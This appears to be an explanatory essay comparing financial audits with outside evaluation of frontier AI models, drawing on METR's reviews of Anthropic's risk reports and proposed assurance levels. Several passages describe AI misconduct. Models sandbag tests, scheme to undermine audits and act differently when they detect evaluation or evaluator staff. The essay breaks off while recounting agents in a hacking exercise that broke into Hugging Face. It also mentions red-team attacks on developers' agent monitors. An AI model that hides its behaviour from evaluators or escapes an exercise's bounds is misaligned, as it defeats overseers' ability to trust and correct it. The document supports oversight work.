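# Financial auditing as a model for evaluating AI models: where the comparison holds and where secrecy breaks it

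## What is a financial audit, and what do AI evaluators do that resembles it?

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Companies listed on a stock exchange must generally be audited every year. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers act on the auditor's opinion, though almost none of them see the evidence behind it.

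Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers of frontier AI (today's most capable general-purpose models) now let outsiders examine their models and practices, and many people call this auditing too. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work. Developers have also voluntarily committed to outside audits under the White House Accord of September 2026. Here, "auditor" means an accountant who examines financial statements, and "evaluator" means an outside organisation that examines an AI model or its developer, whatever its contract calls it. The two questions are whether the comparison holds well enough for outsiders to trust an AI evaluation as investors trust an audit, and what happens to the comparison when the evaluator's findings or working terms are secret.

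### Managers, auditors and investors

Tarn Bicycles, an invented company, has a few thousand shareholders. For the past year, its managers report sales of $40 million, a profit of $2 million, and $6 million worth of bicycles and parts in two warehouses. These figures are claims, and the managers have a stake in them because their bonuses, and perhaps their jobs, depend on the profit. The shareholders cannot walk round the warehouses or read the invoices, so they rely on the conclusions of an accounting firm that can.

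The rules for auditors of US-listed companies come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), Tarn's managers are responsible for the accounts, and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on them. The auditor's basic duty is to investors, and it outranks the working relationship with the managers. The auditor must also be independent of Tarn in both fact and appearance. Appearing independent means that a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would believe the auditor capable of judging impartially. Finally, the auditor must exercise professional scepticism, which means assuming neither that the managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and weighing evidence both for and against their figures.

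At the end of the audit, the auditor addresses a short report to the shareholders and the board of directors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a clean report must contain the auditor's opinion, the accounting rules used to judge the accounts, the year the firm began auditing the company, and a statement that the auditor examined evidence "on a test basis", meaning by sampling. For most listed companies, the auditor also describes the hardest judgments of the year and how the audit dealt with them. The supporting counts, letters and calculations stay in the auditor's files.

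Financial audits exist because owners cannot watch managers. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that people who manage "other people's money" will not guard it as carefully as partners in a small firm guard their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and defines "agency costs" as the sum of what the owner spends on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring the owner, and the loss that remains because the manager still makes choices the owner would not have made. The paper sets out to use these costs to explain, among other things, why managers would voluntarily hire independent auditors. Roughly, investors who cannot check the accounts will pay less for the shares, so a manager who wants to sell shares gains by letting somebody check.

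The British Parliament made audits compulsory in 1844 after a run of fraudulent share companies, left them to each company's choice in 1856, and made them compulsory again for most companies in 1900, according to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a history from a British inquiry into the audit market. In the United States, the stock market crash of 1929 led Congress to require audited prospectuses in 1933 and audited annual reports from exchange-listed companies in 1934, when it also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. Congress had considered using government auditors instead. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, recounts that Senator Alben Barkley asked the accountants' representative who audited the auditors. He replied, "Our conscience," and Congress still accepted the profession's proposal.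 *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined the annual reports of 1,528 companies and found that about 80% already had auditors in 1933, up from under 30% in 1900. It estimates that the 1934 mandate added 8 percentage points at most, though some of the companies without auditors were large. This fits Jensen and Meckling's theory rather well, but it is evidence of how many companies had audits, not of how good those audits were.

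### How large an error, and how sure the auditor must be

An auditor tries to find the material mistakes in Tarn's books, not every mistake. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) treats an error as material if a reasonable person would very probably think it important. Many accountants start from a rule of thumb that an error under 5% is too small to matter, which for Tarn's profit means under $100,000. The bulletin accepts this rule only as a first step.

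Suppose Tarn has booked $80,000 of January's profit in December. The error is 4% of profit and passes the rule of thumb. But if Tarn's bank may call in its loan when annual profit falls below $1.95 million, the error is very likely material, because the correct profit is $1.92 million and the error hides a breach of the loan agreement. The SEC staff give similar examples: a small error that turns a loss into a profit, conceals a missed forecast, triggers a bonus for the managers or covers up an illegal payment. Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel out. If Tarn materially overstates its sales and its costs by the same amount, the profit is right but the accounts are still misleading. The bulletin is the staff's interpretation and lacks the force of a rule, but it makes clear that materiality is a judgment about readers, which arithmetic can only assist.

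The auditor then needs reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material error, whether from a mistake or fraud. The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance that falls short of certainty. At Tarn, the auditor counts the bicycles on a sample of shelves, compares the count with the stock records, and writes to a sample of shops to ask whether they owe what Tarn's books show.

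Accountants did not always do this much. In an English case of 1896 over a cotton mill, one judge held that taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty, and another called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". In 1938, it emerged that senior managers of the American company McKesson & Robbins had hidden their thefts by inflating its stock and its customers' debts by about $20 million. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had tested neither. They protested that the tests were optional at the time and that the managers had told them to omit some. According to the PCAOB speech, the profession made both tests mandatory wherever the sums were material, while the SEC was still investigating. The meaning of "reasonable" has therefore changed over time, often in response to failures.

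What a sample shows about the rest of a company's records depends on how reliably those records are kept, so auditors care about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch its own errors. At Tarn, the person who orders tyres cannot also approve the payment for them, and every bicycle that leaves a warehouse has a dispatch note that goes to the accounts office. US securities law requires listed companies to maintain such controls, which managers build and assess. If the audit covers controls, the auditor also looks for any "material weakness" in them and gives a separate opinion on whether they work.

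The auditor records all its work in the working papers, the written record behind the opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to follow what the team did, who did it, when, and what they concluded. If the team checked every fortieth invoice starting from number 452, the file has to show that. It must also include whatever the team found that contradicts the final conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should record the disagreement there. The firm keeps the file for seven years. Supervisors read it, and a later auditor of the same company or an outside inspector may read it too, but the standard does not include shareholders such as Tarn's among the readers.

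### Four kinds of opinion

The auditor's conclusion takes one of four forms. In an unqualified, or clean, opinion, the auditor finds that the accounts present Tarn's finances fairly in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) covers the other three.

Suppose a flood closes Tarn's smaller warehouse at the end of the year and nobody can count the bicycles in it. Accountants call this a scope limitation, meaning that the auditor could not examine something they needed to. If the rest of the accounts are sound, the auditor may give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for any corrections a count might have led to. An auditor can also qualify an opinion because the accounts break an accounting rule in a way that is material but contained, such as leaving certain leases out of the company's debts. The PCAOB requires a qualified opinion to use the word "except"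 or "exception" and rules out "subject to" as too weak.

An adverse opinion is an auditor's finding that the accounts as a whole are not fair. Tarn would get one if its managers valued the factory and machines at an appraiser's estimate instead of at cost less depreciation, which the accounting rules require, and the error affected too many figures for a single exception to cover.

In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion. That would be the outcome if Tarn had counted no stock for two years and lost the records of what its machines had cost. It is also the usual outcome when managers significantly restrict what the auditor may examine. An auditor who has concluded that the accounts are wrong must report the error and may not issue a disclaimer instead. A disclaimer should also leave out the list of tests the team did perform, because readers might take comfort from the list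 and overlook the lack of an opinion. The vocabulary of these reports is so fixed that an investor can learn the main point from one word.

### What AI evaluators do

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, and its developers cannot fully predict what it will be able or inclined to do. They have to test it, and outsiders must either test it too or take the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The paper reserves "audit" for a systematic examination, by a qualified party, that gives others assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard.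 It reports that most outside assessments today rest on public information and publicly available products. Several of its authors work for evaluators and so have an interest in the field's growth, but this account of current practice is hardly flattering to the field.

AI evaluators most often test a model's abilities and behaviour. They assemble a set of tasks, give the model the tools it would have in real use, run it many times and score the results. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. Others measure what it tends to do, such as following instructions or misreporting its own work. Tarn's bicycles stay the same when an auditor comes to count them, but a model may behave differently depending on who it thinks it is talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment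 from August 2026 in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model was led to believe it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but with supposed employees of AI companies, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the adjustment harder to spot.

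Evaluators also review risk reports, which are developers' written arguments about how dangerous their models are and why the risk is acceptable. Evaluators check each report against the evidence, including any unpublished test results the developer provides, and state where the argument holds and where it does not. This work looks more like an audit than anything else they do, because a company makes claims about itself, an outsider tests them, and other people rely on the outsider's conclusion.

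When a model has done something harmful or unintended, an evaluator may examine the logs and the model's recorded reasoning to establish what happened and whether the developer's account is right. Unlike an audit, this kind of investigation starts from a suspected failure and has no annual timetable, so its closest equivalent in accounting is a fraud inquiry.

The newest proposal, made in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is to embed outside evaluators at frontier developers, with access at Anthropic comparable to that of its own risk teams. Financial auditors often spend weeks at a client's offices too, because they need to talk to people as well as read documents, and the same reason applies to AI evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an outsider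 as none, and said that "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

The organisations that do this work are few and not much alike:

- METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete on their own, and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for models that deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals.
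- Transluce, a nonprofit lab under the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and ran the experiment on whom they believe they are talking to.
- Faculty, a British AI company that now belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, brings a large commercial firm into the field.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models, in some cases before release.

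The government institutes provide some of the better evidence that outside testing achieves something. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes found safety problems when they tested models before release, and the developers then fixed them. Nobody can count the problems that the tests missed.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four assurance levels for AI, and place the best current practice at the lowest level, where evaluators still depend heavily on what the developer tells them. Evaluators could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. In a financial audit, by contrast, reasonable assurance is routinely supposed to cover fraud, though auditors have not always met that standard. Higher levels of AI assurance require deeper access to unpublished material, which developers usually grant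 through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

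## Which parts of a financial audit carry over to AI evaluation?

By the end of an audit, Tarn's auditor knows what the company pays for its frames, which shops are behind on their bills and how little it earns on each children's bicycle. The auditor publishes none of this information, which rivals would like to have, but shareholders still rely on the audit opinion. In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues say the key parallel with AI is that outsiders can read a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that other people use.

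Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors and much of it makes sense only to experts. But the public has good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how badly that has gone in other industries. An outside examiner with private access avoids both problems. Anthropic gave much the same reason, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for granting a METR team access close to an employee's. Financial auditing shows that such an arrangement is possible. Whether it works for AI depends on how much of the system around an auditor's opinion has a counterpart in AI evaluation, and some of the counterparts that Brundage and colleagues propose are weaker than others.

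| In a financial audit | Nearest equivalent in AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements, which managers prepare | System cards and risk reports, which developers write | Partly: the developer makes claims and an outsider tests them, but the claims are mostly about probabilities and have no common format |
| Internal controls over the accounts | Safeguards such as monitoring, security and release checks | Well: outsiders can test them and have begun to |
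| The distinction between error and fraud | The distinction between a developer's mistakes and its deceptions | Well, except that the model may also deceive |
| Professional scepticism | The same attitude towards developer and model | The attitude carries over, but evaluators have less power to insist on evidence |
| Duty to investors above duty to the client | Duty to users and the public above duty to the developer | So far only as a principle that evaluators may adopt |

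### Claims and safeguards

A system card is the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its tests and their results. Brundage and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of a company's accounts. A risk report is arguably the closer match, because it commits the developer to conclusions that could be wrong. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one section deals with misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend, and sets out eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong. An evaluator can work down such a list much as an auditor works down a balance sheet. (The same section includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Accounting has no equivalent.)

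The claims being checked are different, though. Tarn's accounts are in dollars, mostly describe a year that is over, and have to add up. A manager who invents a sale must also invent the cash or the debt that goes with it, so the auditor has two chances to catch the lie. A statement that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" has no comparable cross-check. As Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), developers do not usually make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's August report also lists changes to the thresholds by which Anthropic judges its own models, whereas Tarn's managers cannot change the accounting rules.

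Accounts also cover the whole company, while a system card typically covers one model. Brundage and colleagues warn of an "abstraction error", in which an evaluator is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. Tarn's auditor would make this error by counting only the tidy warehouse and vouching for both. A developer may have unreleased models, or internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It may loosen a filter the week after the test. Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. A developer with a well-guarded public service may also store its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where a thief can reach them.

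Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine whole companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of something similar, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Findings about AI systems can also go out of date faster than financial ones. What Tarn's auditor concludes about last year can stay correct indefinitely, but a finding about an AI system may mislead within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse automatically when an assumption behind it fails.

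Internal controls carry over better. Their AI counterparts include software that watches AI agents for misbehaviour, limits on who can copy a model's weights, and the checks a model must pass before release. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October, METR announced similar results after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system.

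Financial auditors and AI evaluators both look for weaknesses, but their methods differ. Tarn's auditor checks that the person who orders the tyres did not also approve the payment, but does not test the controls by trying to steal tyres, whereas an evaluator looks for vulnerabilities by attacking the model. An auditor who finds a serious flaw in Tarn's controls must also decide whether it is a material weakness, a term that investors know. Evaluators have no equivalent agreed term to distinguish severe vulnerabilities from minor ones.

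### Fraud, scepticism and duty

The distinction between error and fraud carries over because checking records will catch an honest mistake, but catching a lie requires asking who controls the records. Unlike a financial auditor, an AI evaluator must also consider that the model itself may mislead. It might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before models could scheme well enough to undermine an audit, and that much time has now passed.

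AI evaluators can adopt an auditor's scepticism, but they need leverage to act on it. If Tarn refuses to show its stock records, its auditor can issue a disclaimer of opinion, and a listed company cannot simply do without an opinion. Brundage and colleagues likewise want evaluators to draw adverse inferences when a developer withholds something without a good reason. But developers mostly volunteer for evaluation, so an evaluator who declines to reach a conclusion leaves the developer roughly where it was, perhaps with some embarrassment.

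The auditor's duty to investors carries over least well to AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators owe their duty mainly to AI users and the wider public. In finance, the PCAOB's rules impose the duty to investors, and its inspectors check auditors' work. No such body supervises AI evaluators yet, so their duty to the public depends on their own principles and their contracts.

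### Four levels of assurance

Accountants already offer conclusions of different strengths. A full audit gives reasonable assurance. A cheaper "review" gives limited assurance, and the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose extend this idea, and they differ in how much the evaluator sees and how much the evaluator has to take on trust.

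**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks or months and concerns one AI system. The evaluator can question several versions of the model, read its recorded reasoning and switch its safety filters on and off. The developer also supplies an organisation chart, some unpublished information about the system and formal statements about how it trained the model. The evaluator takes these statements largely on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This work can expose dangerous abilities that show up under standard testing and glaring gaps between a developer's policies and its documents, but not a hidden model or a deliberate lie. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call it an audit.

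**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the evaluator gathers directly. The evaluator reads samples of training logs, records of computing use, release decisions and incident reports, and interviews staff in several departments. It repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving it. It can then conclude, for example, that the developer ran its tests as described and followed its release rules. Tarn's auditor also samples records and repeats checks, but it has to look for fraud as well.

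**AAL-3, high assurance,** takes years. Several evaluators have full access to every model, the training data and internal messages about safety, and they may examine anything that worries them. Someone other than the developer pays them. They could report that the developer had done no secret training runs above an agreed size. Readers must still trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one evaluator is honest and competent. A reader who expected the developer to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on this level where the stakes were very high.

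**AAL-4, very high assurance,** could let evaluators conclude that a developer had kept to a restriction even if it had tried hard to evade it. Separate teams inspect data centres at short notice, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers, while the computers keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. The evaluators assume little more than that well-studied cryptography is sound and that nobody is using a trick no expert has thought of. The paper borrows here from arms control, and suggests that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need this level.

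Brundage and colleagues guess that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Money is not the main obstacle to AAL-3 and AAL-4, and they give three reasons why those levels are not yet feasible.

Completeness is the hardest part to carry over. Tarn's auditor can check every invoice in the books and still miss a secret loan, because the loan isn't recorded there. At an AI developer, the missing item may be as small as one command that switches off a safety feature, or a USB stick used to carry a model's weights out of the building. The most promising remedy is to account for computing power. Large training runs need a great many chips, so an evaluator who knew what every chip had been doing could work out the largest model that could have been hidden. This is technically difficult, and at the lower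 levels evaluators will probably have to trust the developer's figures.

Evaluators also want to see the material that developers most need to protect. Background checks and dividing secrets among several evaluators help protect it. A more ambitious solution is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. Researchers are working on such proofs for AI, but they are still too slow to compute for practical use at scale.

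The last obstacle is that a developer can change its systems moments after an evaluator approves them. One remedy that needs no new technology is to keep evaluators inside the company. Regulators already work this way at nuclear plants and the largest American financial institutions, and Amodei proposed something close to it in September. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

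### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing match to the audit of a company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count the earliest review among the first AAL-1 audits. That review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), covers the risk that two Claude models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had judged this risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text.

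The best example of how this works is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which concerns an argument from Anthropic's February report. The fear is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work in many fields, including AI development itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. Most of its tests had become too easy to be very informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met this threshold.

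METR had more information than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR still had material from its March review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of that earlier report.

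With this material, METR could find problems that no ordinary reader would have found. The survey's most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards the answer Anthropic hoped for. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify it. METR thought that such conversations could push employees towards safer answers. It had no reason to believe that this had happened, but it had seen only the summaries. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

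METR also disputed the logic of Anthropic's argument. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction might still speed up AI progress enormously, and Anthropic had not addressed that possibility.

METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for problems serious enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. It found several significant problems and no critical ones. The "critical" grade is a kind of materiality test, but with a higher threshold than in finance. Under the SEC staff's reasonable-person test, a miscounted survey might well be material even if the error didn't change the conclusion.

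METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. None of the four opinions in a financial audit quite fits. An auditor who thinks Tarn's profit is right, and has enough evidence of their own, can give a clean opinion on the accounts however poor the managers' workings were. METR instead judged the conclusion and the argument separately, which seems right for a document whose purpose is to make an argument. But METR was persuaded partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That evidence exists only after release, so if it had pointed to a higher risk, it would have come too late to be much use.

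METR published the review in two versions because Anthropic was expected to correct its report. The original version assesses the report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The updated version assumes that Anthropic had acknowledged the missing survey answer and added the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, although it had not yet published either correction. METR therefore dropped one significant and one minor problem from the updated version. In its summary of the two documents, METR advises readers to use the original and promises a further review if Anthropic's actual changes affect its opinion. In this case, AI evaluation was more open than financial auditing, where managers normally correct such errors before the accounts come out and shareholders never learn what the auditor made them change.

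The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report varied a good deal in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. METR had far more unpublished data for its other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

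That disagreement shows what private access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but they give rather different impressions, and only someone who had read both could point this out.

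METR's access for this work was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although METR published only three weeks after Anthropic announced it, and AAL-2 is supposed to take months. Readers did not see most of what METR saw. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

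### What an audit does not promise

Brundage and colleagues write that audits have a weak track record at detecting deliberate fraud, which is also a warning for AI evaluation. Honest mistakes aren't hidden on purpose, so a large enough sample will usually turn some up. But a fraudster chooses where to put a false entry, may know what the auditor checked last year, and can forge replies to the auditor's letters. If Tarn's sales director invents a bicycle shop and gives the auditor an address he controls, he can answer the auditor's letter himself and confirm the debt. The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

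Many people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Accountants call this the expectations gap. It has persisted despite standard wording, a dedicated regulator and decades of practice, so clearer reports alone are unlikely to prevent the same misunderstanding in AI. Brundage and colleagues conclude that those who design AI evaluations must either state openly that an evaluation does not cover certain kinds of deception, or require unusually deep access and demanding tests, with strong penalties for developers who mislead. Readers of an evaluation at AAL-1 or AAL-2 need to be told that it does not cover sophisticated deception.

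METR openly states the limits of its reviews, but a reader who hears only that METR agrees the risk is very low could easily mistake this for a verdict on the whole company. The May review covered one route to catastrophe. METR did not examine the two sections of the same report on chemical and biological weapons, and it relied on Anthropic's summaries of conversations it had not seen. By contrast, a reader of a clean audit opinion on Tarn can at least assume that it covers all of the accounts.

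## Can an AI model be audited before there are agreed standards?

Tarn's auditor can sum up a year of trading in one short opinion because standard-setters settled long ago what the figures mean. Suppose a shop orders 200 bicycles on 28 December and Tarn delivers them on 3 January. The managers would like to count the sale in the old year. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes most American accounting standards, requires a company to record a sale when the customer gains control of the goods, so this one normally belongs to January. Similar rules require Tarn to value unsold stock at what it cost, or at what it is likely to fetch if that is less. The managers and the auditor may disagree about what last year's children's bicycles will fetch, but they both accept the rule for valuing them.

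Under the PCAOB's auditing standards, an auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher, and should generally trust a knowledgeable outsider over the company's own files. A letter from a bicycle shop therefore counts for more than a printout from Tarn's sales department. The standards don't give a sample size for every situation, and auditors use a good deal of judgement. But a PCAOB inspector can compare the work in the audit file with a written rule and conclude that the auditor did too little.

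AI has no settled rules of either kind. When a developer calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low", no rule defines what probability that means, over what period, or how bad an event must be to count. No rule sets how many tests are needed to support the statement, either. METR had to define its own grades for the flaws in Anthropic's risk report. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked for developers, had already warned in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that the usual fixed sets of test questions may not measure what they are supposed to, and that case-by-case evaluations rarely scale.

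The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, an early attempt at a professional standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. Even conflict-of-interest rules without loopholes would not settle what "very low" means.

### Is it too early to verify anything?

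Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in September 2026 that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" comes too early. Developers' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are mostly too vague to verify, and no developer's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model better behaved or only better at the tests. Even forecasts for the next few months are unreliable, because AI systems that help build their successors might suddenly produce something far more dangerous.

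Cotra wants common technical standards that bind the whole industry, including internationally, but thinks nobody can write them without a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what each developer is doing about it and how well those efforts work. She therefore argues that outside investigators should spend less time proving or disproving a developer's case and more time producing evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they would not have to trust their difficult judgements, because they could look at the evidence and disagree. Rival developers could also learn from each other's methods, and lazy or overly friendly evaluators would be easier to spot.

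This turns the financial arrangement round: Cotra's evaluator would publish the evidence, and the opinion would matter less.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which appeared in the same week, examines how to make sure that the access developers have promised to outside evaluators leads to useful results. It is easy to confuse access with evidence when a developer announces that outsiders will see nearly everything its employees see. In its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what it showed overall. Better access would not have resolved that uncertainty. Tarn's auditor rarely has this problem, because the rules determine what a delivery note is evidence of.

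Apollo Research is more optimistic about checking claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a few days after Cotra's essay, drew on auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposed that embedded evaluators should confirm or refute developers' safety claims. The two positions are closer than they look, because developers who know that an outsider will test their claims have some reason to make them testable. For example, an evaluator can check a developer's claim that monitoring software covers every internal use of a model.

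Developers might offer only the claims that are easy to check. Accounting standards deal with this problem by specifying which statements a company must make, so Tarn can't publish its sales and leave out its debts. Until somebody draws up a similar list for AI, an evaluator could confirm every claim a developer makes and still miss the main danger. Cotra makes a similar complaint.

### What a test can show

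Even a precise claim about a model can be hard to test. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The instructions may have been unclear, the model may have needed six hours when it had one, or the software that connects it to its tools may have crashed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up, and that a score partly reflects the wording of the prompt and the model's settings. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, because the model might do more with a better set-up.

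Test results are also hard to interpret when a model passes every task, because the evaluator can't tell how much more the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model's results can depend on how well the evaluator draws out its abilities, a problem that a financial auditor counting inventory doesn't have.

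Tests of behaviour are limited in a different way, because they can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of a clean record (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Over a million uses, that rate means about 3,000 incidents. Auditors face the same arithmetic when they sample invoices, but they draw the sample from the invoices they want to assess. An evaluator usually has to invent the test situations and can only guess how well they represent actual use.

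A model may also have what Apollo Research (2026) described in May as "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use and behave accordingly, for instance more safely during tests. A deceptive model with this ability could look harmless throughout testing. Gasser et al. (2026) write in *AI's Measurement Trap* that there is now direct evidence of frontier models becoming aware that they are being tested, and that models can also detect a test's purpose.

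Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt of Transluce objected that sampling ordinary use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right to me. Sampling real use gives more reliable evidence, but the evidence arrives late.

Agreed tests would create an incentive to game them. Gasser et al. apply Goodhart's law, the idea from monetary policy that people judged by a measure work to improve it and neglect what it was meant to track. Managers game accounting rules too, but in AI, training can also push the model itself towards whatever the test rewards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) add that the companies that make and sell AI also help to design its evaluations, which serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A standard test that developers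 had helped to write and could train against might be worse than no standard.

Results also stop applying when the model changes. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July almost four months later, on 5 November. Testing a finished model just before release comes too late to catch what happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of what such a test could not have caught.

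### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", data proving it had got in. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models. While its own inquiry was still going on, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, who had no standard to follow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

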